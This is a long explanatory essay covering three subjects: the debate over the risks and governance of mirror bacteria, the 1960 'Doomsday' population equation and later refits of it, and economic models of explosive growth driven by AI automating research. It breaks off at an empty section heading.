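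Bacteria regularly get into the body through small injuries and through the lining of the gut and lungs. In a healthy animal, immune cells soon destroy them. These cells detect invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. They also cut an invader's proteins into fragments and display the fragments to other immune cells, which can then organise a more specific attack, including antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium that got into the blood might therefore multiply until it killed its host.

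James Smith, a co-author, made this point at a workshop in Washington in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the workshop. Some people are born without one of the pathways for displaying protein fragments, and they often die young. A mirror infection might impair several such pathways at once. Because many animals share the same basic immune mechanisms, one mirror bacterium might infect many species, perhaps even plants.

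Outside the body, the main checks on bacteria are phages (viruses that infect bacteria), single-celled predators, and the antibiotics that competing microbes release. A phage reproduces by using a bacterium's machinery to copy the phage's genes, which a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read. Predators might be unable to digest a mirror cell, and most natural antibiotics might not fit their targets in it.

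The cell would also need food. Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, but simple substances such as carbon dioxide have no handedness. *E. coli* can grow in laboratory broths that contain only nutrients without handedness. Adamala and colleagues concluded that many natural environments, and the bodies of possible hosts, contain enough of these nutrients for common bacteria to grow.

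The authors were much surer of some steps than of others, as their wording shows.

| Step in the argument | Wording in the *Science* paper | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Phages cannot infect the cell | "intrinsically resistant" | Phages depend on the host's machinery |
| The cell evades many immune defences | "likely" | Experiments on mirror proteins, none on whole cells |
| It grows outside the laboratory | "plausible" | Ordinary bacteria grow without chiral nutrients |
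| Many predators and natural antibiotics fail | "may be resistant" | Digestion and most antibiotics depend on molecular shape |
| It spreads through many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species | "cannot rule out" | Inference from the other steps; comparison with invasive species |

The group gave no probability for the worst case, which needs most of the other steps to hold. These steps are not independent, because they all depend on the same mismatch of shapes. If the mismatch protects the cell from one enemy, it is more likely to protect it from the next. IFLScience reported that Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. The Scientist's headline, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, goes well beyond what the group claimed. David Relman, the signatory whose lecture the article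 covers, spoke of widespread extinctions.

Estimates of when mirror bacteria could be made are imprecise. The *Science* paper gives "at least a decade", and two of its authors later wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps prove difficult. The Scientist puts the cost at about half a billion dollars.

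Adamala and colleagues also considered weakened strains like those proposed at Asilomar, but rejected them because evolution or human error might undo the weakness, and a safeguard in one strain would not stop someone from making another without it. By symmetry, a mirror-image antibiotic should attack a mirror bacterium just as the ordinary drug attacks an ordinary one. Doctors might therefore save some patients, but nobody could treat all the world's forests, soils and seas. The group thought the benefits of making mirror bacteria were small, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them.

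### Could it compete, and would immunity really fail?

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, was among the early doubters. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he expected mirror cells to be at a competitive disadvantage and thought the alarm premature. Nobody disputes the disadvantage, since a cell that can't use most of the food around it will usually grow more slowly than its neighbours.

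Those who warn about mirror bacteria answer that slow growth may not matter if hardly anything kills the cell. Suppose that the ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day, and that phages and predators kill them at the same rate, so their number stays constant. A mirror cell that divided only once every two days would still multiply if it died less than half as often as they did. These numbers are invented. To settle the dispute, ecologists would need to know how much of the death rate comes from enemies whose attacks depend on molecular handedness, and how much the shortage of usable food would slow the cell's growth. They have measured neither for a mirror cell, and at the Washington workshop the microbiologist Karl Thompson remarked that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

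There are also more specific reasons to doubt that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system. In a 2025 letter to *Science*, Ratmir Derda and others proposed that immune systems might recognise mirror glycans. Glycans are the sugar chains that coat cells and help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. Ireland notes that their handedness varies across species, which makes the proposal more believable. The body also produces an enormous variety of antibodies, and the National Academies mention at least one study in which some of them preferred right-handed amino acids. Nobody has tested whether antibodies would form against the proteins on a mirror cell.

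An immune cell that recognised a mirror bacterium might swallow it and then be unable to digest it. But Smith's comparison with inherited immune deficiencies is imperfect, because the microbes that kill those patients have molecules that fit the human body. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from kz24.news, British government advisers pointed out that mirror structure could hamper some mechanisms of infection as well as help a bacterium hide. The *Science* paper argues that a bacterium that meets no resistance may not need them, because unchecked growth in internal tissues does harm by itself. This is reasonable, but it makes the whole case for lethal infection depend on how badly the immune system fails, which no one has measured.

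### Tests that need no mirror bacterium

Experiments can address some of these questions. Chemistry works the same way in mirror image for practical purposes, so an ordinary bacterium given only mirror-image nutrients is in the same position as a mirror bacterium given ordinary ones. *Microbial Primer* (2026) suggests testing how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients and adapt to them. Immunologists can also expose immune cells to mirror proteins and glycans, which cannot reproduce.

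The first results, from computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026), indicate that existing antibiotics would bind poorly to their targets in a mirror cell. This was the least surprising part of the argument, and simulated binding is weaker evidence than a test on living cells. The immune question matters more. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that it "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and some money. The centre has listed such experiments and has grants to support them.

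### Where to stop

Almost nobody defends making a mirror bacterium, but there is disagreement about research that comes close to it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and signatory, said that "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be a bad thing, in a remark that Smithsonian Magazine reprinted.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, addressed the question in a September 2025 *Nature* commentary, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025). According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he considers mirror organisms far beyond present-day science, and he and others think it premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that might benefit medicine. Adamala and colleagues had asked for no new restrictions on mirror DNA, RNA and proteins that are not meant for building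 a cell, and they wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue. But they proposed barring a few precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, and considering whether to monitor sales of certain ingredients. Zhu's concern is therefore partly about how far such a list would extend.

The hardest case so far is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the structure in a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version would make mirror proteins much easier to manufacture, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, though he could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. At the Washington workshop, Ellington, who had thought the alarm premature, said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another participant thought that significant technical obstacles might still remain between the ribosome and a living cell, which would make the red line less urgent.

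In the summer of 2025, John Evans and four co-authors proposed a softer arrangement, in which researchers would stop at agreed points to deliberate before going further. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had signed the *Science* paper. A reply published in *Issues in Science and Technology* under the title *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* objected that deliberation works for legitimate researchers but does too little about people who want to cause harm. It called for a firebreak, a gap between the work that is allowed and the work that could produce an organism. Pauses suit a field in which the main danger is a careless colleague, and they impose little burden. A wide gap offers some protection against malice, but it would also ban work that is harmless when honest researchers do it.

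*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2026) concludes that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the *Science* group's position. The paper applies a framework developed for experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The framework's criteria, which Michael Imperiale had explained in Washington, are whether an experiment addresses a problem that clearly matters to humanity, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the work can be done securely. Mirror bacteria do badly on the second criterion because chemical synthesis already yields the molecules. Gerald Epstein of the research institute RAND objected that weighing risks against benefits is inadequate if the risk is the end of multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could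 justify a risk that was clearly that large.

### Advice, grants and the lack of a law

The signatories followed their paper with a campaign. Eleven of them advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that took part in meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The fund also asked the National Academies to hold the Washington workshop and helped to pay for an American policy meeting with more than 125 participants, described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). A further international conference took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to kz24.news. Much of this activity goes back to the group that gave the warning, so that part is not independent confirmation. The National Academies also state that their proceedings record the views of individual speakers, not a consensus.

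Separately, the British government's science office held a discussion in January 2025. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety recognised the potential risk, saw value in research on mirror molecules and supported more discussion. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went furthest, recommending a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life in a draft report in July 2025. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define red lines well before the technology exists. At a 2025 conference commemorating Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would pose no severe risk.

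These recommendations are only advisory. Alta Charo, a legal scholar at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out in Washington that nobody could enforce the moratorium that UNESCO's committee wants. In February 2026 Ireland saw no sign of one, and as late as October The Straits Times published a call for global rules. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its member states to make any microbe, mirror or otherwise, as a weapon, but it permits peaceful research and has no inspectors. Staff at RAND have discussed using the convention to ban mirror cells outright.

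Funding rules are the closest thing to a binding limit on this research. Several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, but their terms bind only the scientists who accept their money. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, only lists mirror biology in its guidance on research that others might misuse.

Charo also described a similar policy on human gene editing. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit advised against heritable editing until there was a "societal consensus", but never defined one. She called this a veiled prohibition, since nobody could tell when it would end. It did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who later edited embryos and implanted them in women. The 2024 paper similarly objects to making mirror bacteria unless "compelling evidence" of safety emerges, but does not specify what evidence would be compelling.

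### What the warning has achieved so far

The Think Global Health article reports that known work towards mirror bacteria has stopped, and Ireland found that the signatories know of nobody still pursuing it. Both accounts depend largely on people who gave the warning, and neither would reveal a secret project. Even so, a research goal that public agencies were funding in 2019 has lost its best-known supporters. Little research has been given up, because few laboratories were involved and work on mirror molecules continues.

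Nobody could have made a mirror bacterium by 2026, so the warning has not yet prevented one. Its value depends on what happens once the technical obstacles are overcome, perhaps in the 2030s or 2040s. By then many more people will have to hold back voluntarily, and most of them took no part in the 2025 discussions. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that scientists and officials tended to trust self-regulation, but after she described specific scenarios, many experts judged the existing rules insufficient. Many also told her that it was too early to act, and she asked them what signs would show that the time had come.

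Laboratory evidence could show whether the warning was right, which the mere absence of a disaster will not. The alarm would look mistaken if ordinary bacteria starved on mirror-image versions of soil, seawater and blood. That would suggest that mirror bacteria would starve on the natural versions, and a cell that cannot feed can neither spread nor infect. The result would apply only to the types of bacteria tested. Strong immune reactions to mirror glycans and proteins would be less decisive, because they would weaken the case for lethal infection but leave the ecological danger. If ordinary bacteria instead grew well on mirror nutrients, and immune cells and predators failed to break down mirror material, there would be a good case for replacing the voluntary promises with law. None of these experiments requires a mirror organism, and biologists could finish many of them long before anyone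 is able to build one.

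## The population equation that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They had fitted an equation to two thousand years of population estimates. The equation has a finite-time singularity, which means that the population it predicts becomes infinite on a specific date, the one in the paper's title.

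Von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, did not expect the population to become infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that he used the equation to point out that any population growing at an ever faster rate is heading for trouble. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit itself was serious, and for more than thirty years after 1960 the real population was higher than the equation predicted.

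### Why more people might mean faster growth

If births exceed deaths by a constant percentage of the population, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually expect crowding to slow this growth, because more animals compete for the same food and become easier prey. In the standard "logistic" model, the percentage growth rate falls linearly as the population rises, and the population levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow this curve reasonably well.

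Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can form coalitions because they can communicate, whereas animals that cannot communicate well mostly compete with each other. If the coalitions grow large enough, humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then protect itself better and live better than a small one. The researchers therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population size *N*, in proportion to *N* raised to the power 1/*k*.

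To find *k*, they gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The figures came from encyclopaedias, almanacs and publications of the League of Nations and the United Nations, and they discarded any that seemed to be copies of one another. They then chose the numbers in their equation by least squares, a method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. With *t* as the year, the result was

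N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date has a stated error of plus or minus 5.5 years, and the population estimates typically differ from the curve by 7 percent. The researchers had expected population size to affect the growth rate only weakly. But *k* came out at 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to the population, so doubling the population roughly doubles its percentage growth rate.

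A deviation of 7 percent over two millennia is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody counted the world's population in the year 1000. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. Such models tend to produce smooth curves, which are easier to fit than real history, with its plagues and famines.

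### How the equation reaches infinity

The assumption about growth can be written as

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

where dN/dt is the number of people added per year and *a* is a constant. Moving every *N* to one side and integrating gives

N^(−1/k) = (a/k) × (t₀ − t)

The constant t₀ depends on the population at some known date. The right side shrinks steadily as time passes and reaches zero at t₀. The left side shrinks as *N* grows, but it is zero only if *N* is infinite, so the population becomes infinite at t₀. Solving for *N* gives the form that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted, a constant divided by (t₀ − t)^k.

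Any power of *N* above 1 in the first equation leads to a date when the population becomes infinite, so even a weak effect of population on growth would have produced a doomsday, though on a different date.

The same formula also gives the doubling time. *N* doubles when (t₀ − t)^k falls by half. Since *k* is almost 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before t₀. The exact fraction is 1 − 2^(−1/k), which is 0.503 when *k* is 0.99. The 1960 paper gives 0.445, which does not follow from its own formula. With 67 years left in 1960, the next doubling should have taken about 34 years.

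Johansen and Sornette's dates for each billion allow a simple test of this rule. World population rose from one billion in 1804 to two billion in 1927, which took 123 years, and the formula gives 112. The next doubling, to four billion in 1974, took 47 years, and the formula gives 50. For the doubling to eight billion, the formula gives only 27 years, but the United Nations dates the eighth billion to November 2022, so it took 48 years, slightly longer than the previous doubling.

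### Squeezed to death

In 1960 people disagreed about whether food and raw materials would run out, and von Foerster and his colleagues sided with the optimists. The population had stayed close to their curve through several technological revolutions, so they concluded that people had always found the technology to feed themselves and would do so for at least three more generations. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." Their formula puts one person on every square metre of land only about eleven hours before the population reaches infinity.

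The paper proposes holding the population constant through birth control in the broad sense, using a mechanism it calls a "peoplo-stat", by analogy with a thermostat. It treats the choice of population level as secondary. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, the birth rate would have to fall by about half, to a little more than two children per family. The paper lists others' suggestions, such as laws, heavy taxes on larger families and the loss of tax deductions. It also mentions emigration into space, and calls it unfortunate that the emigrants could not have a permit to return.

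"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" expressed considerable confidence in the date. By its calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The 1960 forecast extended the curve only 4 percent beyond the last observation, measured in years since the birth of Christ. But nearly all of the curve's population growth falls in that extension, from under 3 billion to infinity.

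The curve also failed when extended into the distant past. It gives a believable 200,000 people a million years ago, but puts the first single human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The three Illinois researchers acknowledged this and explained that their assumption about communication would not hold so far back, but they considered less carefully what might make it stop holding in the future.

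### The critics, and thirty years ahead of schedule

*Science* published eleven pages of critics' letters and a reply on 24 March 1961. Another exchange followed that June, with the demographer Ansley Coale among the critics. In April 1962 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published a further note, *"Projections" versus "Forecasts" in Human Population Studies*.

A projection is what follows from stated assumptions, while a forecast is a claim that something will happen. Demographers often call their figures projections, so anyone who relies on them does so at their own risk. The doomsday paper was also formally a projection, because its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as it has over the last two millennia. But its title names a weekday, so most readers would take it as a forecast.

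The systems theorist Stuart Umpleby collected the exchange in *Papers on World Population*. In a 1990 article, he described it as a dispute about what drives growth. Demographers considered fertility and mortality, while the natural scientists also considered people's ability to communicate and so enlarge their resources. He compared the dispute to a scientific revolution, in which the newcomers saw instability and questioned the established field's assumption of stability.

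The newcomers' formula did well for a while. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in the same journal, *Is "Doomsday" on Target?* In 1987 Umpleby answered a similar question with the title of his note, *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The table compares the formula with present-day estimates of the actual population.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
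|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Umpleby's title was accurate, but population growth had already fallen below the formula's rate when he wrote it. The formula required growth of 2.5 percent in 1987, and the population grew by about 1.8 percent. Johansen and Sornette date the peak growth rate, 2.1 percent, to about 1970. Because the population had been above the formula's curve, the slower growth didn't bring it below the curve until the mid-1990s. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the failure more than a decade earlier.

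### The fall in birth rates

The demographic transition, the change from high birth and death rates to low ones, ended this pattern. In the first stage, deaths fall because of better food, clean water, vaccines and medicine. Births stay high for a generation or more, so the population grows quickly. In the second stage, births fall too and growth slows. Much of Asia, Africa and Latin America was in the first stage in 1960, which is largely why the world's population was growing so fast then.

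Birth rates fall for several reasons. Parents whose children survive need fewer births to have the family they want. Girls who stay at school marry later. Children who could help on a farm cost money in a city. Modern contraception lets couples choose how many children to have. Some governments used force, as India did with sterilization in the 1970s and China with its birth limits from about 1980, but families also shrank sharply in countries without such programmes, such as Brazil. Women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s, and the UN's estimate for 2024 was 2.25.

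That is "a little above two", the family size the doomsday paper had proposed. The world came close to this target mostly without a peoplo-stat, through decisions in several hundred million households. It would be hard to show that the paper had much influence on the outcome.

The transition also shows that the model was wrong to assume that better living conditions always make a population grow faster. This was roughly true as long as most improvements prevented deaths, but once people were healthier, better educated and in closer contact, they chose to have fewer children. Two thousand years of data contained almost no sign of this, because hardly any country had gone through the transition before the nineteenth century. The model's other assumption, that more people discover more useful things, may well be sound, and economists use it to explain growth in output.

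### A new date: 2052

The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette gave the singularity a later date. They first fitted an ordinary hyperbolic curve to UN population figures from the year 0 to 1998, which put the singularity in 2078. When they added oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, as they had done for share prices before a crash, the best fit moved to 2056. To test this, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out a few points at the beginning or the end. Seven agreed fairly well, and from these they derived a date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years.

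The 10-year margin measures how much the date changes when one formula is fitted to slightly different versions of the same data. It does not account for the chance that the formula is wrong. Johansen and Sornette's simpler curve gives a date 26 years from the central one, and the version of the data that ended in 1970 produced a result inconsistent with the others.

They found support in world output and share prices, for which similar curves gave similar dates. By their formula, the Dow Jones index of American shares would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. It ended 2020 at about 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in May 2024. The forecast was not terrible over twenty years, but assuming steady growth of about 5 percent a year from 11,000 would have come closer.

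Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They answered that no real process reaches infinity. In the ideal equations, a coin spinning on a table wobbles faster without limit, but friction stops a real coin. In their view, the slowdown shows that humanity has already entered the transition to a new regime, about 80 years before the singular date. Those 80 years are only 4 percent of the period they studied.

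This is reasonable physics, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Faster growth after 1970 would have counted as evidence that a singularity was coming, and slower growth counts as evidence that one is being rounded off. Because the theory fits both outcomes, it needs an advance prediction of how early the rounding begins and what shape it takes.

### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, plotted the inverse of the population, 1/*N*, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If growth is hyperbolic, this inverse falls in a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. Yakovenko found that growth had been hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000. Earlier growth followed a much flatter curve, so the doomsday equation describes two different periods with a single curve. He attributes the change in growth around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution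 and fossil fuels, and notes that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population over the same three centuries.

The straight line reaches zero in 2030, close to the date of 1960. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Yakovenko concedes that 2040 and 2050 also fit the data up to 2000 quite well. He settles on 2030 because of what he assumes about the years after 2000, when the points rise above the line. To describe them, he replaces the time left, *T*, with √(*T*² + 32²), where both are in years. When *T* is large, this makes almost no difference. When *T* is zero, the expression is 32 instead of 0, so the population reaches a peak instead of infinity:

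N = 2.63 × 10¹¹ / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The formula gives a peak of about 8.2 billion people in 2030 (Yakovenko's figure is 8.23 billion). It fits the record well, giving 8.03 billion for 2023, compared with the World Bank count he used of 8.062 billion.

Squaring *T* makes the years after 2030 a mirror image of those before it, so the projected population falls as fast as it rose, to 5.82 billion in 2062. No data support this half of the curve, because they all come from before the peak. The fall would also require deaths to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year for 32 years. At present, about 62 million people die each year and about 132 million are born. Deaths will increase as the world ages, but births would still have to stop almost completely unless a catastrophe killed enormous numbers of people, and Yakovenko's paper does not describe one.

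The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its demographers estimate births, deaths and migration for each country and age group, then add up the results. Unlike a curve fitted to the total population, this method accounts for the world's large number of young people. Even if each couple has only two children, births will exceed deaths until these large generations grow old.

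The UN could still be wrong about how many children people will want in 2060, and Yakovenko notes that it has recently moved its expected peak closer to the present. A peak well before the 2080s is quite possible, but a peak in 2030 is hard to believe because, by the UN's count, the world passed 8.23 billion people in 2025 and was still adding about 70 million a year. The World Bank's figures are slightly lower, but they give the prediction only another year or so. Yakovenko accepts that the peak might come a decade or two late, though in February 2026 he was still announcing an *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* on his web page.

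### Friday the thirteenth

In early October 2026, the doomsday equation gave a world population of more than 1.5 trillion, while the actual population was about 8.3 billion. About 360,000 babies are born and 170,000 people die on an average day, and there is no reason to expect 13 November to be different.

The equation nevertheless correctly implied that growth could not continue beyond the 2020s as it had up to 1960. Birth rates set a tighter limit. Around 1960 there were about 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, so even if nobody had died, the population could have grown by at most 3.5 percent a year at that birth rate. The formula requires faster growth than this from 1998 on. If every woman of childbearing age had a baby every year and nobody died, growth could reach roughly 25 percent a year, which the formula exceeds at the end of 2022. Growth actually stopped following the formula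 in the 1970s, half a century before the predicted singularity, and the equation gave no reason to expect the change in that decade.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, go further and question the infinity itself, which appears only if the model treats time as continuous. If one calculates each year's population from the year before, every result is finite and the calculation continues past the singular date. This is correct, but before 2040 the yearly version of the doomsday equation still gives more people than the earth has atoms. Their more important objection is that such models contain no food supply, contraception or other limit, so they cannot show when a limit will take effect. They conclude that the singular date has practically nothing to do with the timing of a slowdown.

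The curve also does not show what would follow. Johansen and Sornette described three possible futures for the years around 2052: a severe decline, with the rich living behind fortifications; a gradual change to a society that values knowledge over material wealth; and the settlement of other planets, after which growth might accelerate towards another singularity centuries from now. All three are compatible with the same curve. Choosing between them would require knowing why people have children, what they invent and how they treat each other, which cannot be inferred from 24 estimates of population size.

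## Economic growth that accelerates without limit

If world output grew by 2 percent a year for the next 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research funder Open Philanthropy, makes this calculation in *This Can't Go On*. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling much faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth at the present pace must end in stagnation, collapse, or an "explosion", a period of much faster growth that soon reaches the limits.

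The calculation rules out very little about the next hundred years. Growth could slow so gradually that no generation would notice, and at 0.2 percent a year output would take about ten times as long to grow by the same multiple. Explosive growth could not last long, since by Karnofsky's figures output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

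Energy sets a nearer limit. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, people would need the light of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Heat would stop this growth much sooner. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* points out that, at that rate, waste heat would make the earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

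Economic output measures value, which can grow without using more matter or energy. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, calls doing more with less "ephemeralization". He estimates that a courier on horseback carried letters at about 0.03 bits per second, while optical fibres carry billions. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, the economist Ryo Horii argues that adding a constant number of new goods each year can keep measured output growing steadily, even if no quantity grows exponentially.

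Karnofsky answers this objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, then imagines a whole year of such seconds, lived by as many people as there are atoms in the galaxy. Growth of 2 percent a year would pass this total in about 9,150 years. He grants that growth might continue in theory, so his conclusion depends on a judgment, plausible but not a law of physics, that people can get only so much value from a given amount of matter.

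### From people to ideas to more people

Economists still rely on one assumption behind the 1960 population equation, that a larger population makes more useful discoveries. Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

An invention costs the same to make no matter how many people use it. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until incomes fall back to subsistence. Better technology then soon leads to a larger population instead of higher incomes, and the larger population improves technology faster. The percentage growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size, as von Foerster had assumed.

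Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from 1 million BCE to 1990. In his main regression, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, when rising seas cut several regions off from each other until about 1500. If Kremer was right, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre.

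| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and Tasmania had neither. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120. But the calculation assumes that, without his mechanism, every order would have been equally likely. Large land masses also have more climates, more wild plants to cultivate and more animals to tame, so they might have developed more advanced technology anyway.

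Kremer's model explains why the acceleration would stop. Once technology advances too fast for population to keep up, incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. By his regression, today's population of 8.3 billion should be growing by more than 4 percent a year, but it is growing by less than 1 percent.

The effect on technology depends on the idea production function, an equation for how fast researchers add to knowledge. In the form that the economist Charles Jones proposed, with *A* for the level of technology and *S* for the number of researchers, it is

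dA/dt = c × S × A^φ

where *c* is a constant. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if the easy ideas go first. If φ is below 1 and the number of researchers grows at a steady rate *n*, technology settles at a growth rate of *n*/(1 − φ). With *n* at 1 percent and φ at 0.5, that gives 2 percent a year. With *n* at zero, people still make discoveries, but the percentage growth rate drifts down towards zero. An abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Is an Economic Growth Explosion Imminent?* (2024) accordingly begins from the prediction that growth will stagnate, and may even end, as the world's population stops growing and then shrinks.

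### Machines in place of researchers

In the past, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander argued in *1960* (2019) that slower population growth broke this loop, and that AI might restore it by turning money into researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) likewise suggests that AI that can replace human labour could bring back the accelerating growth of the past. Economists usually define explosive growth as growth about ten times faster than in recent decades, or roughly 30 percent a year.

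Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out what this would take. If machines do all the research, the stock of machines and other capital, *K*, takes the place of the researchers:

dA/dt = K × A^φ

When the number of researchers is fixed, φ must exceed 1 for technology to reach infinity at a finite date, but any φ above 0 is enough when machines do the research. Better technology raises output, people invest part of that output in more machines, and the machines do more research. Higher output doesn't increase the number of human researchers in this way, or at least it no longer does.

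Aghion and his co-authors call growth that reaches infinite output at a finite date a "Type II" explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. This can happen if machines make all goods while technology improves at an ordinary pace. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year and people invest a quarter of that. Capital then grows by 10 percent a year before wear and tear, and by 20 percent once technology has doubled the output per dollar. Growth can keep accelerating as technology improves because production no longer needs labour.

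More surprisingly, partial automation can be enough. Let α be the share of tasks that machines do in making goods, β their share in research, and σ a measure of how strongly new ideas raise output. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if

σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

If σ is 1 and the other three are one half, the left side equals 2, so automating half of the work would be enough. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that φ is −2, machines must do more than three quarters of the tasks in both goods and research. Jones has since noted that a step in the published proof is wrong. The economist Philip Trammell found the mistake and supplied a correct proof, so the condition still holds.

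### Tasks that hold up the rest

The condition for partial automation assumes that more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another, but often it can't. If a job takes ten hours and a machine instantly does nine hours' worth of the work, the job still takes an hour. Aghion and colleagues think that most tasks complement each other in this way, so that the least productive tasks limit output. Growth then explodes only if machines can do every essential task. Otherwise, the tasks that people still do limit output, and workers may go on earning a large share of income even when they do very few tasks.

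Machine calculation has become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated and may have slowed. Power stations have improved only modestly in that time, because thermodynamics limits how much work they can get from heat. An economy that needs both computing and power will grow at a pace set largely by improvements in power generation.

Research may also have bottlenecks. If scientists have already made the easy discoveries, a machine may read faster than they do but faces the same shortage of good ideas. Aghion and his colleagues compare the machine to a better fisherman at the same pond. They also describe an incentive problem, in which inventions follow one another almost instantly and each is obsolete before it earns any money. Firms would then stop paying for the research that still needs people, and growth would taper off.

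These objections are strong against infinite output but weaker against explosive growth. Growth of 30 percent a year for 20 years would multiply output by about 190, which would still be possible if the ultimate limits were a thousand times today's output. The equations don't determine whether such growth will happen, because it depends on how much machines can do before the first severe bottleneck, and especially on whether they can take over physical work and build more machines without people.

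### Three attempts to test the idea

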